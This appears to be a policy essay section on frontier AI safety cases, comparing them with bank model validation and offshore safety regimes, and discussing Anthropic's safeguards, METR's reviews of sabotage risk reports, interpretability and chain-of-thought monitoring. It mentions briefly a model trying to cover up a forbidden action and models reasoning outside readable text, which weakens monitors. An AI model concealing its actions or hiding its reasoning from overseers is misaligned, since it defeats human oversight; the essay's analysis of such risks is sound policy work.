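The clearest effect of a safety argument on a release came when a developer could no longer argue that its model lacked a dangerous capability. Anthropic had ruled out that its earlier models would give people significant help in making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 it announced that it could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4, though it had not shown that the model could give such help. It launched the model with stricter safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model. Its own policy would not have required these measures if tests had still clearly shown that the model could not give such help.

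This counts as an effect on design if the safeguards are considered part of the system, but the underlying model stayed as capable as before. No law caused the change, although a company would be embarrassed to ignore such a policy after publishing it.

Later cases are less clear. The government's interventions in June 2026 changed who could use certain models, but it acted through export controls and a request rather than by rejecting a safety argument. METR's criticism of the February report led Anthropic to plan changes to the text rather than to a model. On 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated research, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. METR may have hastened the admission, but Anthropic also had to satisfy investors and their lawyers in the filing.

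Some developers published safety reports too late to change a release, or not at all. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model, TechCrunch reported. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 but did not publish its first report on the model's sabotage risk, a voluntary pilot, until the autumn. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is dated 28 October. The gap was shorter for Opus 4.6. METR (2026) published its review in March, a month after the sabotage report, and found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly.

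Reports tied to a release also miss models that a company uses only internally. By Mowshowitz's account, adding Anthropic's newest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A model that writes code for its successor can affect safety before any customer sees it. Anthropic's August report covers some unreleased models and describes a review before internal use. The EU code instead asks for an outline of how the company plans to develop its model over the next six months. This gives the AI Office some warning while the company can still change its plans. HSE often lacked such warning when a detailed safety case arrived late in a platform's design.

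### No simpler model to fall back on

A lender that can't explain its neural network can use logistic regression instead. In the Spanish test of consumer loans, that switch would have reduced predictive performance by only a few per cent. A frontier developer can't make a similar switch, because nobody knows how to build an interpretable model that writes software or proves theorems as well as the opaque ones. It could release an older, weaker model, whose faults people have had longer to find, but that model would be just as hard to interpret.

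A law that required a full explanation of every frontier model would therefore either ban them or, more probably, lead officials to accept a partial explanation. The lessons from credit about choosing inputs or limiting interactions also transfer poorly, because a credit model may have 300 inputs with names such as "missed payments", while a language model has many billions of parameters and its developers did not choose what any of them would represent.

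Interpretability researchers try to understand what happens inside these models. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding neural networks, which had proved difficult. It now gives priority to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. According to Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier.

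Anthropic's team has had success translating a model's internal activity into text, and the company uses monitors built on such tools. The team also investigates particular incidents, such as a model's attempt to cover up something it was not allowed to do. Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Like the post hoc explanations that lenders use, the explanations these tools produce may be inaccurate. Researchers can check them much as lenders check theirs, by altering a model's internal activity and watching its behaviour, but they can test only a small share of what a language model can do.

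In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts. Almost no neurons made sense in the last layer of one early image model, but 99–100% of them did after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same model size and training data. His working hypothesis is that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If he is right, developers may be able to make models more readable without giving up much, and a duty to explain could push them to do it. But understanding individual neurons may not be enough for a safety case, which requires developers to predict what the whole model will do. A person can read every tree in a boosted model and still be unable to follow the whole.

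Frontier AI companies can adopt banks' review procedures more easily than banks' simple models. Under the EU code, officials presume that a company has allocated responsibilities properly only if the executive who monitors its systemic risks does not also run research or product development. This separation resembles the independence of model validators at banks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) compares these rules with practice in other safety-critical industries and gives companies a checklist. An independent reviewer can reject a safety argument even when nobody fully understands the model, just as a validator can reject a credit model after seeing it fail on later loans.

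### What a duty could still influence

Developers can choose how much of a model's reasoning stays readable, though they can't choose a fully readable model. Many models work through a problem in text, called a chain of thought, before answering. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists transparency into this reasoning among the safety measures that may be appropriate under the EU code, along with filtering training data and giving people access in stages. The code also includes an example of what a company should tell the AI Office: that a model's reasoning has become harder for humans to read.

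Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to monitor it. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers could counter this by training models differently or by rejecting designs that do more reasoning internally, though they might lose some performance, as a lender does when it adds a monotonic constraint. A duty that made it harder to release a model with unreadable reasoning could lead developers to make these changes, while a duty to mention the problem in a report might not. Even readable reasoning can mislead, since a model may leave out something that affected its answer.

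Limits on use are easier to impose. A developer that can't show that a model is safe for biological research could block questions about it from the general public and answer them for vetted laboratories. The developer then has to show only that the limits hold, which may be easier than showing that the model lacks dangerous knowledge. Banks similarly limit use when they approve a new credit model only for small loans.

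Staged release gives a developer time to find rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 sessions, and 1,000 organisations each run ten sessions a day in a 30-day trial. The developer can expect about three such failures, with a 95% chance of at least one, but it still has to notice them. If it instead launches the model at 100 million sessions a day, it can expect about 1,000 failures on the first day. The trial will reveal much less about deliberate misuse, because the developer would not knowingly pick attackers for it.

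A regulator that wanted to influence these choices would do best to ask about them directly, much as a targeted explainer reports on the inputs that matter for the feared harm. For example, the regulator could ask which dangerous tasks the model can complete without writing down its reasoning. The answer can be tested, and a developer that dislikes it can change the model.

### Whether safety cases should be compulsory

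Supporters of mandatory safety cases want the developer, rather than the government, to carry the burden of proof. Companies know far more than officials about their models, and each has reason to release quickly when its rivals do. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that a draft federal bill Anthropic circulated that year would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted that the bill would be better than nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Under a safety case regime, a regulator could refuse a model because the developer's argument was poor. METR's judgement of the February report shows that a model could be refused on these grounds even when the developer's conclusion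 is right.

Critics reply that offshore operators had well-understood equipment and records of past leaks, and that HSE had inspectors who could scrutinize both. A new AI regulator would depend on the companies for data and compete with them for staff. However, once METR had access, its fairly small team found important weaknesses in both of Anthropic's 2026 arguments about automated research. Staffing may therefore be an easier problem to solve than access, and a law could require access.

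A more serious objection is that an accepted safety case would create false assurance. The Nimrod's safety case did so before 14 people died, and an AI company has stronger commercial reasons to conclude that its model is safe. The company can also change its risk thresholds. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects a developer to do this, or find another way to ignore a threshold, if its model crosses one in a way that seems harmless. Anthropic's August report described revised thresholds for automated research and biological weapons, though the company may have had good reasons for revising them.

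Voluntary reports already carry this danger, and no one has the power to reject them. A regulator could reduce it by fixing the thresholds before the developer tests the model, and by paying a separate team to argue that the model is dangerous. If Anthropic had not put a definite claim in writing, METR could not have shown that "not yet by a factor of 2" was misleading. If companies made vaguer claims to avoid such criticism, a regulator could return their reports for revision.

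Delay could also do harm. A three-month review would keep useful models from customers, including people who want to find security flaws before attackers do. If a developer finished a new model every three months, its own staff would always be working with a model one generation ahead of the public's. Companies in countries without the rule could catch up. Regulators could avoid some of this delay by not reviewing every model from the beginning. The EU code lets a company cover several related models in one report, and has lighter rules for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. If the duty applied before internal use, developers could not use the model privately during the review, but this would also slow their research, including safety research.

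Methods for evaluating frontier models may be too immature for safety cases and safety reports to work. With unusually good access to one company, METR estimated the acceleration there at a factor of about two, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. Developers are running out of tests that can show a model is incapable of causing serious harm, and nobody can yet show that a model is trustworthy by examining its internal workings. A regulator would therefore have to either refuse every advanced model or accept weak proof that amounts to guesswork.

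Supporters answer that this uncertainty exists whether or not developers have to write it down, so releasing a model without a safety case is also acting on a guess. But regulators would still need to know how much uncertainty to accept, and legislators would have to set that level. They might start with the few harms for which tests are most developed, and allow a developer with weak evidence to release a model only to vetted users.
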